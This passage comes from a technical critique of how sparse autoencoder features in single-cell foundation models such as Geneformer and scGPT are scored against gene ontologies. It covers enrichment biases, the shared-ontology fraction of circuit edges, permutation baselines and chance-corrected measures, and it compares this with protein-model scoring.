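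These rates do not apply directly to SAE features, which come from a different procedure with shorter lists, but the underlying problem is the same. Goeman and Bühlmann mention the closely related case of testing a cluster of genes for Gene Ontology terms. A significant result may mean that the list has a special connection with the term, or only that the term's genes depend on one another.

Their preferred remedy is to shuffle the people between the groups and recalculate, which leaves the correlations between genes intact. Features have no groups to shuffle, but one could compare them with gene lists that are similarly co-expressed, for example by picking a gene at random and adding the 19 genes that correlate with it most strongly in the same cells. If 50% of such lists get a term, an annotation rate of 52.4% is unremarkable.

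### One finding under several names

The number of terms a feature matches also overstates the evidence. Suppose five of a feature's 20 genes belong to a narrow term with 50 genes. Its parent term has 100 genes and its grandparent 200, but neither includes any more of the feature's genes. Against a background of 20,000 genes, the three p-values are about $10^{-9}$, $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $10^{-6}$. All three terms will normally pass the significance threshold, but they rest on the same five genes.

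The repetition also occurs across databases. Feature 1573, whose strongest genes include MKI67, TOP2A, CDK1 and AURKB, has matches in the Gene Ontology, KEGG, Reactome and STRING. All four cover cell division, one of the best-studied processes in biology, so the four matches are not independent confirmations.

Repetition has little effect on the annotation rate, because a feature counts as annotated whether it matches one term or 50. It has a much larger effect on totals, such as the atlas's 340,000 matches, and on any score based on whether two features share a term. Some methods try to remove it. *Avoiding the pitfalls of gene set enrichment analysis with SetRank* (Simillion, Liechti and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that discards a gene set if it is significant only because it overlaps with another significant set. In the example above, that could leave only the narrow term. The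 atlas counts every pair of a feature and a significant term.

### Expression data inside the databases

Part of the agreement is circular because some of the reference data also comes from gene expression. The Gene Ontology's IEP annotations are based on expression patterns, and STRING uses co-expression as one type of evidence in its confidence scores. If two genes are linked in STRING partly because their expression rises and falls together, and a model trained on expression puts them in the same feature, the match confirms only that both sources contain the same correlation.

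STRING's co-expression evidence can affect few of the atlas's matches, at least in Geneformer, where STRING supplied only about 1% of them. The atlas doesn't break down its Gene Ontology matches by evidence code, so the share that depends on IEP is unknown. Repeating the tests without IEP annotations or STRING's co-expression evidence would be an easy way to find out how much the matches depend on them.

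That filter would not remove a less direct kind of circularity. Haynes and colleagues describe a cycle in which large screens, many of them expression experiments, help determine which genes researchers study next and for which functions. The resulting annotation can come from a careful laboratory assay and carry the best evidence code, even though expression data influenced the decision to run the assay. The annotation can still be correct, but processes visible in expression data have had a better chance of entering the databases, which benefits models trained on expression data.

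### Labels that change with the release

A feature can also gain or lose its label while the model stays the same. Haynes and colleagues counted 32,259 human annotations in 2001 and 185,276 in 2017. New annotations can create or remove matches. In the earlier example, two hits in a ten-gene term gave $p \approx 0.00004$. If curators expand the term to 40 genes and none of the new ones is on the feature's list, the p-value rises to about 0.0007. If 1,000 terms are tested and this is the only match, it would pass the significance threshold at the first p-value but not at the second.

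The atlas does not state which Gene Ontology release it used. Claye and colleagues name the 2025 collection of biological processes, so others can repeat their tests with the same terms. Changes between releases are a poor explanation for agreement between two models if one researcher labelled both with the same files. They matter more when comparing studies, or when someone reruns the atlas's tests a few years later and gets a different annotation rate.

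### Whether simpler methods would do as well

A defender of the models can accept all of this and reply that co-expression is real biology. DNA repair genes rise in expression together because the cell needs their products together, and a network that learns this from unlabelled counts has learned something true. Kendiukhov draws a similar conclusion from the atlas, that the models contain co-expression and pathway structure but very little about which gene regulates which.

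The reply is fair, but it changes what needs proving. Biologists could find co-expressed genes with a table of correlations long before foundation models existed. Recovering these genes shows that the model adds something only if simpler methods recover less from the same data.

To test this, one could run the same enrichment test on gene lists from the raw counts. The lists could come from clustering genes into modules by their correlations, or from calculating principal components, the directions along which cells vary most, and taking the 20 genes with the largest weights on each. The cells, background set, databases and list length would have to match those used for the SAE features. The test should also include a baseline from a broader sample of tissues alongside the K562 one, because Geneformer may have learned patterns from its 104 million training cells that aren't detectable in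 2,000 leukaemia cells. If modules from the broader sample had an annotation rate near 52%, the SAE features' rate would be no evidence that the model adds anything, but a rate of 20% for the modules would count strongly in the model's favour.

No direct comparison of this kind seems to have been published for SAE features. In the atlas, Kendiukhov makes one that looks similar, comparing the features with the 50 main directions of variation at each layer, found by singular value decomposition (SVD). Only 189 of Geneformer's 82,525 features point in nearly the same direction as one of these. Of these features, 14.3% have a term, compared with 52.5% of the others. Kendiukhov concludes that standard methods would miss most of the biology in the model.

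The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The SVD directions come from the model's activations, so the comparison doesn't involve the raw data. It also tests the SAE features that resemble those directions, not the directions' own gene lists. The other features make up 99.8% of the total, so it is unsurprising that 98.7% of terms occur only among them.

A comparison with raw data exists for another part of the models, the attention weights. These weights determine how much a transformer draws on one gene's position when it updates another's, and some researchers use them as a map of which genes interact. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, tested how well the weights predict which other genes change when experimenters turn down a single gene in K562 cells. Geneformer's attention weights scored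 0.704 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, and plain correlations between genes scored 0.703. A gene's variance, which contains no information about pairs of genes, scored 0.881.

In RPE1 cells, a line from the retina, attention did beat correlation, 0.748 to 0.658, but variance was again ahead at 0.866. When experimenters turned genes up instead of down in K562 cells, attention scored lower than correlation, 0.55 to 0.65. The full title of the July 2026 journal version, which begins *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*, states that attention adds nothing to single-gene measures such as variance for this task.

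These results do not show how SAE features would perform, because attention is a different part of the network and the task did not involve ontology terms. The variance result is still a good reason to include very crude baselines, such as a list of the 20 most variable genes in each cluster of cells, which might match more ontology terms than expected.

### Features without a term

The biases also make a feature made up of neglected genes unlikely to get a label. Maertens, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Functionally Enigmatic Genes in Cancer*, found that many genes implicated in cancer are poorly studied and that enrichment analysis will probably miss them. For example, when Haynes and colleagues linked the gene PTK7 to a common lung cancer, databases still listed its protein as an "orphan" receptor. A drug directed at PTK7 has since completed an early clinical trial. Before the work by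 Haynes and colleagues, a feature for PTK7 and similarly neglected genes might have matched no ontology term and looked like noise.

Other unlabelled features probably are noise, or arbitrary products of the SAE's training. One way to check is to train another SAE on different data or from a different random starting point and see whether the same features recur, since they often don't. Claye and colleagues trained SAEs on two collections of immune cells and found a set of features that recurred in both. Recurrence makes noise unlikely, but it doesn't show what a feature means. In the same study, nearly half the features got no label from either the enrichment test or the immunologist, so gaps in the Gene Ontology can't be the only reason features go unlabelled.

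A feature may also do a job inside the network that has no counterpart in the cell, such as tracking the input's length, a gene's place in the ranking, or how confident a prediction should be. There is a hint of this in Kendiukhov's atlas, which measures how many layers each first-layer feature persists for by looking for features with nearly the same direction in later layers. Of the features that last for no more than three layers, 59.6% have a term, compared with about three (3.7%) of the roughly 80 that last for four to ten.

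Kendiukhov takes this as a sign that the model rebuilds its biological content at every layer. The persistent features could be the network's bookkeeping, though the atlas does not test what they do. Switching them off would help test this, because losing a bookkeeping feature should disturb predictions for genes of every kind, while losing a feature for an unrecorded process should mainly affect one group of genes.

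## The shared-ontology fraction and the arithmetic of overlap

The shared-ontology fraction is calculated over edges, so its value depends on which pairs of features count as edges in Kendiukhov's circuit study and on how easily two term sets overlap.

### How an edge is made

For the main Geneformer experiment, Kendiukhov chose 120 source features to switch off, 30 from each of layers 0, 5, 11 and 15 (layer 0 is the first), because they had many strong ontology terms. For each source feature, the procedure used 200 K562 cells:

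1. Run the cell through the model and record the activations at every layer.
2. Encode the activations at the source layer with that layer's SAE, set the source feature to zero and decode.
3. Rerun the later layers from the altered activations.
4. Encode the later layers of both runs with their own SAEs, and subtract to get the change $\Delta$ in each later feature.

The decoder is linear, so zeroing a feature with activation $z_f$ shifts the model's activation vector by

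$$\boldsymbol{\delta} = -z_f\,\mathbf{w}_f ,$$

where $\mathbf{w}_f$ is the feature's direction in the SAE's dictionary. Kendiukhov adds this shift to the original vector, so the part of the activation that the SAE can't reconstruct stays in place.

Two numbers then summarise the 200 changes in each later feature. One is Cohen's $d$, the mean change divided by its standard deviation across cells:

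$$d = \frac{\bar{\Delta}}{s_\Delta} .$$

The other measure is consistency, the share of cells in which the change has the same sign as the mean. A pair becomes an edge if $|d| > 0.5$ and consistency is above 0.7. For normally distributed changes, a $d$ of 0.5 implies that about 69% of cells agree in sign, so the two conditions largely duplicate each other.

Cohen's $d$ measures how steady a change is, not how large it is. If a target feature falls by an average of 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.01, $d$ is −1 and the pair becomes an edge. If it falls by an average of 1 with a standard deviation of 3, $d$ is −0.33 and the pair doesn't become an edge. An edge can be indirect, since a layer-0 feature may affect layer 17 through the layers in between.

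The thresholds look reasonable for 200 cells, where a $d$ of 0.5 is about seven standard errors from zero. Kendiukhov also tried cut-offs of 0.7 and 1.0, and the shared-ontology fraction changed by at most six percentage points. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) applied the same thresholds to all 4,065 sufficiently active features in layer 5 and found 1,393,850 edges, but used only 20 cells per feature. With 20 cells, a $d$ of 0.5 is just over two standard errors from zero, so more of those edges could be due to chance in which cells were sampled.

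### What the fraction counts

Let $E$ be the set of edges and $T(f)$ the term set of feature $f$. The labelled edges are those with terms at both ends:

$$E_L = \{(s,t) \in E : T(s) \neq \varnothing \text{ and } T(t) \neq \varnothing\} .$$

The shared-ontology fraction is the share of labelled edges whose term sets have anything in common:

$$S = \frac{|\{(s,t) \in E_L : T(s) \cap T(t) \neq \varnothing\}|}{|E_L|} .$$

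The published value for Geneformer on K562 cells is 52.4%, but only the preprint gives the counts behind its own figure. In the preprint, Kendiukhov counts 52,116 edges, of which 31,176 are labelled and 16,507 share a term. The edges that share a term are therefore $16{,}507/31{,}176 = 52.9\%$ of labelled edges and $16{,}507/52{,}116 = 31.7\%$ of all edges. The journal version also mentions the number 31,176, but describes it as the number of edges whose genes appear in a certain expression vocabulary.

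The preprint treats percentages of labelled edges as percentages of all edges. It concludes that "over half of the model's computational pathways" connect related features, and later refers to the 47% of edges that share no term, but both statements hold only for labelled edges. Whether the other 20,940 edges connect related features is unknown. If better databases labelled them, the share of all edges with a shared term could be anywhere from 31.7%, if none of them had one, to 71.9%, if all of them did. Leaving out the unlabelled edges is defensible, but the result then describes only the 60% of edges that the databases cover.

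That 60% is a product of the study's design, because every source feature had terms and an edge could lack them only at its target end. In the exhaustive study of layer 5, Kendiukhov traced features whether or not they had terms, and 53.8% of them had at least one. If the targets had terms at a similar rate, independently of the sources, fewer than a third of the edges in that study would have terms at both ends.

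The 31,176 labelled edges are also far from independent observations. They come from 120 source features, which have an average of 434 targets each, including unlabelled ones. All edges from one source use the same source term set, so one very common term in that set can add hundreds of matches.

### How often unrelated term sets overlap

Suppose there are $V$ terms, all equally common, and two features have $a$ and $b$ of them. If the second feature's terms are a random draw, each one misses the first feature's set with a probability of about $1 - a/V$. All $b$ of them miss with a probability of about $(1 - a/V)^b$, which is close to $e^{-ab/V}$ when $a$ is small compared with $V$. The chance of at least one shared term is therefore

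$$P(\text{overlap}) \approx 1 - e^{-ab/V} .$$

The exponent contains the product of the two sizes, so long term sets matter a great deal. With 2,000 terms:

| Terms on source | Terms on target | Expected shared terms | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 150 | 8 | 0.6 | 45% |
| 150 | 150 | 11.25 | nearly 100% |

An annotated Geneformer feature has about eight terms on average, and 150 is realistic for the best-annotated features. The preprint describes a layer-0 feature labelled "Nervous System Development" that shares 142 terms with a single target, so it must have at least 142 terms.

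Real terms are not equally common. If a share $q$ of features have a term, two unrelated features both have it with probability $q^2$. A term that 30% of features have therefore gives two such features a 9% chance of a match from that term alone, three times the chance from all 2,000 terms in the first row of the table. If the source feature already has the term, the chance is 30%. Kendiukhov does not report how common each term is among the features, so we can't tell how many matches come from a few broad terms.

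Terms that occur together have the opposite effect, making overlap less likely. Suppose the 2,000 terms form 500 families of four, such as a narrow process and three broader ones above it, and a feature always has all four or none. A set of 8 terms is then two families, and a set of 150 is about 38. The chance that two 8-term sets overlap falls from 3% to 0.8%, and the chance that an 8-term set overlaps a 150-term set falls from 45% to about 14%. The formula can therefore overstate how often unrelated features share a term. A permutation null, which shuffles the real term sets among features, requires neither assumption about the terms.

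The circuit study contains a real example of large sets making overlap unavoidable. Kendiukhov compared the targets found by switching features off with the features that tend to be active together with source-layer features. From layer 0 to layer 5, 90.6% of the targets were also in the second group, which Kendiukhov took as validation of both methods. But the second group contained 4,101 features, and only 4,576 features in layer 5 are active at all, according to Kendiukhov's atlas, so targets chosen at random from the active features would have had an overlap of 89.6%. For the other two layer pairs, the overlaps were 94.8% and 91.7%, compared with 95.0% and 91.8% for random selection.

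### What pooling five databases does

Kendiukhov merges the terms from all five databases into one set per feature, so a match in any of them counts. This gives two features more ways to overlap. Suppose two databases have 1,000 terms each, and every feature has four terms from each. The chance of a match is 1.6% in either database alone and 3.2% in the two combined.

This doubling assumes that the databases match independently, but they often cover the same processes, such as cell division, and a second match doesn't change the score. The true effect of pooling in this example is therefore between no increase and a doubling.

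In practice the pool is mostly the Gene Ontology and Reactome, which supply nearly 90% of Geneformer's matches. Shared TRRUST terms are rare and easy to misread. Such a term can mean that both gene lists are rich in targets of the same transcription factor, which is different from one feature containing the regulator of the other's genes.

Pooling also enlarges the denominator, so it can lower the fraction. If 100 edges have Gene Ontology terms at both ends and 50 of them share one, the fraction is 50%. If adding Reactome labels 40 more edges, 10 of which share a term, and creates no new matches among the first 100, the fraction drops to $60/140 = 43\%$. Separate figures for each database would show which effect is larger, but neither version of the study gives them. The preprint names the releases it used, including the January 2024 version of the Gene Ontology, so others could calculate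 them.

### Other ways to score the same pair

The any-shared-term rule gives a pair of features that shares one broad term the same score as a pair that shares 142 terms. Several established measures make finer distinctions, and an invented pair of features shows how they differ. The terms are real, but the proportions of genes are made up. "Organelle organization" is the broader term above the other four.

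| Term | Share of genes | Information content | Source has it | Target has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| organelle organization | 1/8 | 3 | yes | yes |
| chromosome organization | 1/32 | 5 | yes | no |
| telomere organization | 1/128 | 7 | yes | no |
| mitochondrion organization | 1/32 | 5 | no | yes |
| Golgi organization | 1/128 | 7 | no | yes |

Information content measures how specific a term is. If a share $p(t)$ of all genes belongs to term $t$, then

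$$IC(t) = -\log_2 p(t) .$$

A term that includes every gene scores 0, and each halving of the share adds 1.

Jaccard overlap divides the number of shared terms by the number of terms that either feature has, which here is $1/5 = 0.20$. A weighted version sums the terms' information content instead of counting them. It gives a lower value, $3/27 = 0.11$, because the one shared term is the least specific.

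Semantic similarity compares terms through their position in the ontology, so two terms can be similar without being identical. Philip Resnik's measure is the information content of the most specific term that lies above both:

$$\text{sim}_{\text{Resnik}}(t_1,t_2) = IC(c) ,$$

where $c$ is that common ancestor (or the term itself, if the two are the same). For "telomere organization" and "Golgi organization", $c$ is "organelle organization", so the score is 3. Dekang Lin's measure puts this on a scale from 0 to 1 by taking account of how specific the two terms are:

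$$\text{sim}_{\text{Lin}}(t_1,t_2) = \frac{2\,IC(c)}{IC(t_1)+IC(t_2)} .$$

For the same two terms it gives $6/14 = 0.43$.

The Resnik score for the invented pair stays at 3, but the Lin score rises to 0.78. Both measures compare single terms, so a researcher still has to decide how to combine the scores to compare whole sets. A common method finds each term's best match in the other set and averages the scores.

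| Rule | Score for the invented pair |
|---|---|
| Any shared term | 1 (a full match) |
| Jaccard | 0.20 |
| Jaccard weighted by information content | 0.11 |
| Resnik, average of best matches | 3, where the narrowest terms would score 7 against themselves |
| Lin, most specific terms only | 0.43 |
| Lin, average of best matches | 0.78 |

Lin's average is high because "organelle organization" appears in both sets, and any term compared with itself scores 1, however broad it is. Semantic similarity therefore doesn't automatically solve the problem of broad terms. Its main advantage is that it can detect a relationship between terms that don't match exactly. If one feature's only term is for making hexoses and another's is for breaking them down, the any-shared-term rule and Jaccard both give 0, although the two processes are closely related. Resnik and Lin would both give a score above 0 because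 the terms share the ancestor "hexose metabolic process".

Jaccard has a drawback for these data: the score is low whenever the two sets differ greatly in size. If a source has 150 terms and a target has 8, the score can't exceed $8/150 \approx 0.05$, even if the source has every one of the target's terms. Dividing the overlap by the size of the smaller set would give 1 in that case, but it would favour features with very few terms. No single measure is clearly right, so it is reasonable to report several and check whether the conclusion holds under each.

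Kendiukhov already uses graded measures in the atlas, grouping unannotated features by the Jaccard overlap of their gene lists and weighting each term by its rarity among features to map the annotated ones. A common form of that weighting is the natural logarithm of one over the term's frequency, which would give a term that 30% of features have a weight of 1.2 and a term that 0.1% have a weight of 6.9.

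*SAEs on AIDO.Cell* also reports a graded score for the Gene Ontology overlap between pairs of features. It links features whose top genes overlap substantially and finds an average score of 0.247 within the resulting groups, compared with 0.018 for all pairs. The all-pairs average is a useful baseline, but some increase within the groups was certain because the Gene Ontology terms come from the same top genes that define the groups.

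### The same edges under a different rule

Kendiukhov scores the circuits in a second way, and the result seems to contradict the first. This analysis combines the 96,892 edges from all four experiments and labels features using only the Gene Ontology. Of these edges, 37,088 have labels at both ends. Kendiukhov builds a reference graph of "known biology" by linking processes that share at least three genes. Among the labeled edges, 29,864 (80.5%) connect processes with no such link, and Kendiukhov calls them candidate novel relationships.

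In one analysis, about half the labelled edges connect related features, while in the other, only 19.5% connect processes already known to be related. Both results can be correct because the shared-ontology fraction compares whole term sets, which gives long lists many chances to match, while the novelty analysis compares the processes used as labels. A link between two features that share 100 terms could still count as novel if the processes used as their labels have fewer than three genes in common.

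The size of the reference graph also affects how many pairs count as novel. The labels include 1,126 different processes, which can form about 633,000 pairs. If all 14,021 links in the graph connect these processes, they cover only 2.2% of the pairs, and about 98% of randomly chosen pairs would also count as novel. On that assumption, edges connect known pairs roughly nine times as often as random choice would, and the 80.5% novel share is a poor measure of how much new biology the model contains. The journal version warns that many of the candidates are probably artefacts of genes that rise and fall together.

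The preprint's examples also seem to conflict with its stated rule. One of its top novel pairs is Golgi organization and the response to endoplasmic reticulum stress, for which it lists 43 shared genes, including CALR and HSPA5. Two other top pairs have 20 and 22 shared genes. If the two processes in each pair have these genes in common, the rule should have classified all three pairs as known. These may be counts of something else, such as genes that the features share, but the preprint doesn't explain them.

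A further analysis splits the edges into pairs of individual genes, taking the top ten genes from each feature and filtering for stronger evidence. By then hardly anything matches:

| What counts as related | Counted among | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The features share any term from five databases | labelled edges, Geneformer on K562 cells | 52.4% |
| The same rule (preprint counts) | all 52,116 edges in that experiment | 31.7% |
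| The features' process labels have at least three genes in common | 37,088 edges with Gene Ontology labels, four experiments | 19.5% |
| The two genes share at least two Gene Ontology processes | 975,369 gene pairs | 1.14% |
| STRING or TRRUST lists the two genes as a pair | 975,369 gene pairs | 0.15% |

These percentages have different denominators, so the differences between them don't measure the effect of the rule alone. Still, a reader who saw only one row could conclude either that the circuits mostly repeat textbook biology or that they are almost entirely new, depending on the row.

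### Precision and recall in protein models

Researchers can score the features of protein language models more directly. These models take sequences of amino acids as input, and the curated database Swiss-Prot marks which positions in a protein belong to a binding site, a structural motif or another known element. Researchers can therefore check a feature's activation at each position against these annotations.

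Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained SAEs on ESM-2, a protein language model, and compared the features with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts. Precision is the share of a feature's active positions that belong to the concept. Recall is the share of the concept that the feature finds. The F1 score combines them and is high only if both are high:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} .$$

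Simon and Zou counted a feature as matching a concept if F1 exceeded 0.5 in one set of 25,000 proteins and again in a separate set of the same size. The second set guards against chance matches.

The typical match in a gene-expression model scores low on the same measure. In the earlier example, 3 of a feature's 20 top genes were in a term with 200 genes, and the enrichment test gave $p \approx 0.001$. Precision is 15%, recall is 1.5% and F1 is 0.03. The low recall is partly due to the length of the list, since 20 genes could cover at most a tenth of the term. Still, a significant enrichment is much weaker than a match in the protein studies.

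The scoring rule affects the results for proteins too. One ESM-2 feature fires on two positions in a type of domain (a distinct section of a protein) that is hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision is perfect, but its recall is 0.011, which gives an F1 of 0.02. Simon and Zou calculate recall per domain, so that finding any part of a domain counts as finding it. The feature's recall and F1 then both become 1.0. This is sensible for a feature that detects a small part of a large structure, but it gives that feature the same recall as one that marks the whole domain.

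The number of matches also depends on how many features there are to match. Simon and Zou found up to 2,548 matching SAE features per layer but at most 46 matching neurons. (A later review, *From conservation scores to language models* (2026), gives the number of SAE features as 2,309.) However, each layer has 10,240 SAE features and only 320 neurons, so the best match rates are about 25% and 14%. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026), which evaluates models of tissue images, notes that a model with more features "has mechanically more chances to match", so it sorts every model's features into the same number of groups before scoring them.

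Extra chances can't explain all of the SAEs' success in ESM-2. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights and trained new SAEs on the result, no features matched the Swiss-Prot concepts, although hundreds still responded to particular amino acids. The score also varies between models. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used the same method with dictionaries of equal size and found matches for 233 of 476 concepts in a 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 model. In an 8-million-parameter version, two types of SAE matched 72 and 95 concepts.

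Position-level labels have gaps that can make a correct feature look wrong, so precision calculated against these labels is likely to be too low. Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025), in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, used SAE features to identify at least 491 missing labels in CATH, a database that classifies protein structures.

Geneformer and scGPT have no equivalent of these labels. The Gene Ontology records that a gene can take part in DNA repair, but not whether it is doing so in a particular leukaemia cell. If a feature fires on that gene in only some cells, the database can't show which activations are correct.

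## What the fraction should be compared with

A shared-ontology fraction of 52.4% would mean almost nothing if two unrelated features shared a term half the time. In the preprint, Kendiukhov described the figure as "far above what would be expected by chance" because there are thousands of possible terms, but did not calculate a chance level. That reasoning leaves out how many terms each set contains. The journal version gives the chance level.

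### Shuffling the term sets

To estimate the chance level, Kendiukhov keeps the edges as they are and reassigns the terms:

1. Collect the term sets of all the features in one SAE layer.
2. Hand them out again at random among the features of that layer, without splitting any set.
3. Do the same for every other layer, and recalculate the fraction over the edges.
4. Repeat this 500 times and average the results.

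Because each set stays whole, a narrow term stays with the broader terms above it, and a common term remains as common as before. Shuffling within layers also accounts for some layers having more terms than others.

The table gives results for sources that Kendiukhov chose because of their annotations. The multi-tissue SAEs were trained on an equal mix of K562 and Tabula Sapiens activations and cover only four of Geneformer's layers.

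| Model, cells and SAEs | Observed | Shuffled mean ± SD | Ratio | Chance-corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneformer, K562 cells, K562 SAEs | 52.4% | 8.5 ± 0.9% | 6.2 | 0.48 |
| Geneformer, K562 cells, multi-tissue SAEs | 68.5% | 23.4 ± 2.0% | 2.9 | 0.59 |
| Geneformer, Tabula Sapiens cells, multi-tissue SAEs | 68.1% | 23.4 ± 2.2% | 2.9 | 0.58 |
| scGPT, Tabula Sapiens cells | 50.9% | 12.3 ± 1.3% | 4.1 | 0.44 |

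All four rows have the same P-value, given as P < .002. A permutation P-value is the share of arrangements that score at least as high as the real one, and the real one counts as an arrangement too. If none of the 500 shuffles reaches the observed fraction, then

$$P = \frac{0+1}{500+1} \approx 0.001996 ,$$

which is the smallest value that 500 shuffles can give. With 9,999 shuffles, the same data would probably have given 0.0001. The P-value therefore can't show which row is furthest from chance. The standard deviations say more: the observed fractions lie between 20 and 49 standard deviations above their shuffled means, so luck is not a serious explanation for any of them.

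A bigger problem is that Kendiukhov chose the source features because they had many terms, and the shuffle takes those terms away. According to the counts in Kendiukhov's atlas, an annotated feature in layer 0 has about nine terms on average, but the layer-0 source for nervous system development has at least 142. After a shuffle, that source will usually have far fewer terms, and so far fewer chances to match.

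This alone can produce a large ratio. If the edges in the earlier example with 2,000 equally common terms were drawn at random, they would contain no biological information, but sources with 150 terms would still share at least one term with 8-term targets 45% of the time. If nearly all the other features in the layer also have 8 terms, shuffling would put the chance level near 3%, giving a ratio of about 15.

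Real term sets are messier than the example, so it doesn't show that the ratio of 6.2 is spurious. Randomly drawn sources also scored above the shuffled level. But 8.5% is the chance level for ordinary features, and the level for the 120 selected sources is probably higher, by an unknown amount.

### Ratios and chance-corrected shares

The order of the rows depends on the correction for chance. Dividing the observed fraction by the shuffled mean puts Geneformer with K562 SAEs first and the multi-tissue SAEs last. But a fraction can't exceed 100%, so the highest possible ratio depends on the chance level. A chance level of 23.4% limits the ratio to 4.3, and one of 8.5% limits it to 11.8. Even if every labelled edge had shared a term, the ratio for the multi-tissue SAEs would have been below 6.2.

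The chance-corrected share avoids this by dividing the excess over chance by the largest excess possible. With $S$ for the observed fraction and $S_0$ for the shuffled mean, it is

$$c = \frac{S - S_0}{1 - S_0} .$$

It is 0 at the chance level and 1 if every labelled edge shares a term. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of how well two raters agree, has the same form. The formula follows from a simple model in which a share $c$ of the edges connects truly related features, which always share a term, and the rest match at the chance rate:

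$$S = c + (1-c)\,S_0 .$$

For Geneformer with K562 SAEs, this gives $0.48 + 0.52 \times 0.085 = 0.524$.

On this measure, the multi-tissue SAEs rank first and scGPT, which ranked second by ratio, ranks last. If we subtract the chance rate instead, the three Geneformer rows are almost level at 43.9, 45.1 and 44.7 percentage points above chance, and scGPT is lower at 38.6.

The multi-tissue SAEs had a raw fraction 16 points higher than the K562 SAEs, and Kendiukhov suggested in the preprint that they capture cleaner and more universal biological programs. But their chance level is also 15 points higher. Almost none of the advantage remains after subtracting the chance level, and some remains in the chance-corrected share. The ratio of raw fraction to chance level favors the K562 SAEs.

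The chance-corrected share is better for comparing conditions with different chance levels, because its maximum is the same for all of them. Interpreting it literally, as the 48% of edges that connect related features, depends on a model that is surely too simple. Any error in $S_0$ also affects both measures. If the right chance level for the selected K562 sources were 30%, for example, the ratio would fall from 6.2 to 1.7 and the chance-corrected share from 0.48 to 0.32.

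### Thousands of edges from about a hundred sources

Geneformer's 52,116 edges in K562 cells come from only 120 sources, and all the edges from one source share its term set, so they are not independent observations. The other three experiments used 90 sources each. Targets also recur, and Kendiukhov found one feature in layer 16 that responds to 93 of the 120 sources.

A few sources with very many edges could also strongly influence the fraction. When Kendiukhov traced every sufficiently active feature in layer 5, the median feature had 284 edges and the largest had 2,138. The preprint lists between 79 and 8,028 edges for each of the 120 selected sources, though by a count that totals about 165,000 edges instead of 52,116.

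The shuffles allow a rough estimate of how much the edges depend on one another. If $N$ independent edges each had an 8.5% chance of a match, the standard deviation of the fraction would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.085 \times 0.915}{N}} .$$

If the preprint's 31,176 labelled edges were independent, the shuffled fractions would vary by 0.16 percentage points. They actually varied by 0.9 points, as much as you would expect from about 960 independent edges. The same calculation gives about 640 independent edges for scGPT, about 450 for the multi-tissue SAEs with K562 cells, and about 370 for those SAEs with Tabula Sapiens cells.

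The permutation P-value already allows for this, because every shuffle uses the same network of edges. The uncertainty of the observed fraction is a separate matter, and the published table gives no interval for it. One could get an interval by resampling the sources:

1. Draw 120 sources at random from the original 120, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. (Drawing 30 from each layer would respect the design.)
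2. Keep all the edges of each source drawn, and recalculate the fraction.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Suppose each source has equally many labelled edges, and the share that match varies between sources with a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error is then $25/\sqrt{120} \approx 2.3$ points, and the interval is about ±4.5 points. Treating all 31,176 edges as independent would give ±0.6 points. The 25 points are a guess, but if they are roughly right, the difference between Geneformer's 52.4% and scGPT's 50.9% is well within sampling error.

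Kendiukhov tested how stable the edges are when the number of cells changes. With the same 20 sources, the edges from 100 cells and from 200 cells had a Jaccard overlap of 0.64. Because the sources were fixed, this test doesn't measure how much the fraction would change with other sources. Resampling by source is also limited, because it ignores the repeated targets and relies on a single training run of each SAE.

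### Comparison pairs from the same model

The most direct way to fix the null is to shuffle term sets only among features with similar numbers of terms. If the observed fraction were still far above the new chance level, the size of the sources' term sets could not explain it. But the selected sources are among the best-annotated features in their layers, so few other features have a similar number of terms. Those few may cover the same popular processes, such as cell division, which would make the chance level too high.

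One could instead swap individual terms between features, so that each feature keeps its number of terms and each term keeps its number of features. This breaks up the families of narrow and broad terms, and doing so raised the overlap from 14% to 45% in the earlier example. The resulting chance level would therefore probably be too high as well, so a fraction that clearly exceeded both chance levels would be convincing.

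Unconnected pairs are a simpler control because they leave the real term sets in place. For each source, one would calculate how often it shares a term with later features that did not change when the source was switched off. A source with 150 terms has 150 terms in both the connected and unconnected pairs, so its long list can't create a difference between them. The 120 K562 sources form about five million possible pairs with features in later layers, and only about 1% of these became edges. Kendiukhov's tracing already measured the changes in later features, so this comparison might not require running Geneformer again.

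The unconnected features must be active in the same cells. As Kendiukhov notes, some features have no edges because they are inactive in K562 control cells, and such features may also have unusual term sets. A fair comparison would match each target with an unconnected feature from the same layer that is active about as often and has about as many terms. If 52% of edges and 45% of these matched pairs shared a term, an edge would be very weak evidence that two features are related, however far the 52% exceeded the shuffled level.

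Connected pairs could still score higher simply because their gene lists are alike. One of the preprint's example circuits runs from a layer-5 feature labelled "DNA Metabolic Process" to a layer-6 feature with the same label, and the two share 126 terms. If their top genes are largely the same, the shared terms follow automatically. Ruling this out would require comparing connected pairs with unconnected pairs whose gene lists overlap as much and whose genes are equally co-expressed.

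The journal version tests whether co-expression explains the edges' effect sizes, but not whether it explains the shared-ontology fraction. For each of 31,176 edges, Kendiukhov took the strongest correlation between any top gene of the source and any top gene of the target. This score explained less than 1% of the variance in effect sizes, and Kendiukhov concludes that the edges contain structure that pairwise gene correlations do not.

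That conclusion goes further than the test allows. The test included only pairs that were already edges, so it can't show whether co-expression determines which pairs become edges, or why about half of the labelled edges share a term. The score is also crude. It is the largest of the 225 correlations between one feature's 15 top genes and the other's, and a maximum over that many may be fairly high even for unrelated features.

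### Models that have learned nothing

Pairs from a trained model alone can't show whether the fraction depends on training. A transformer with random weights has learned nothing about cells, but it still takes data from real cells as input and passes each gene's vector from layer to layer. If its features shared terms as often as Geneformer's, the fraction would reflect the input, the architecture and the scoring.

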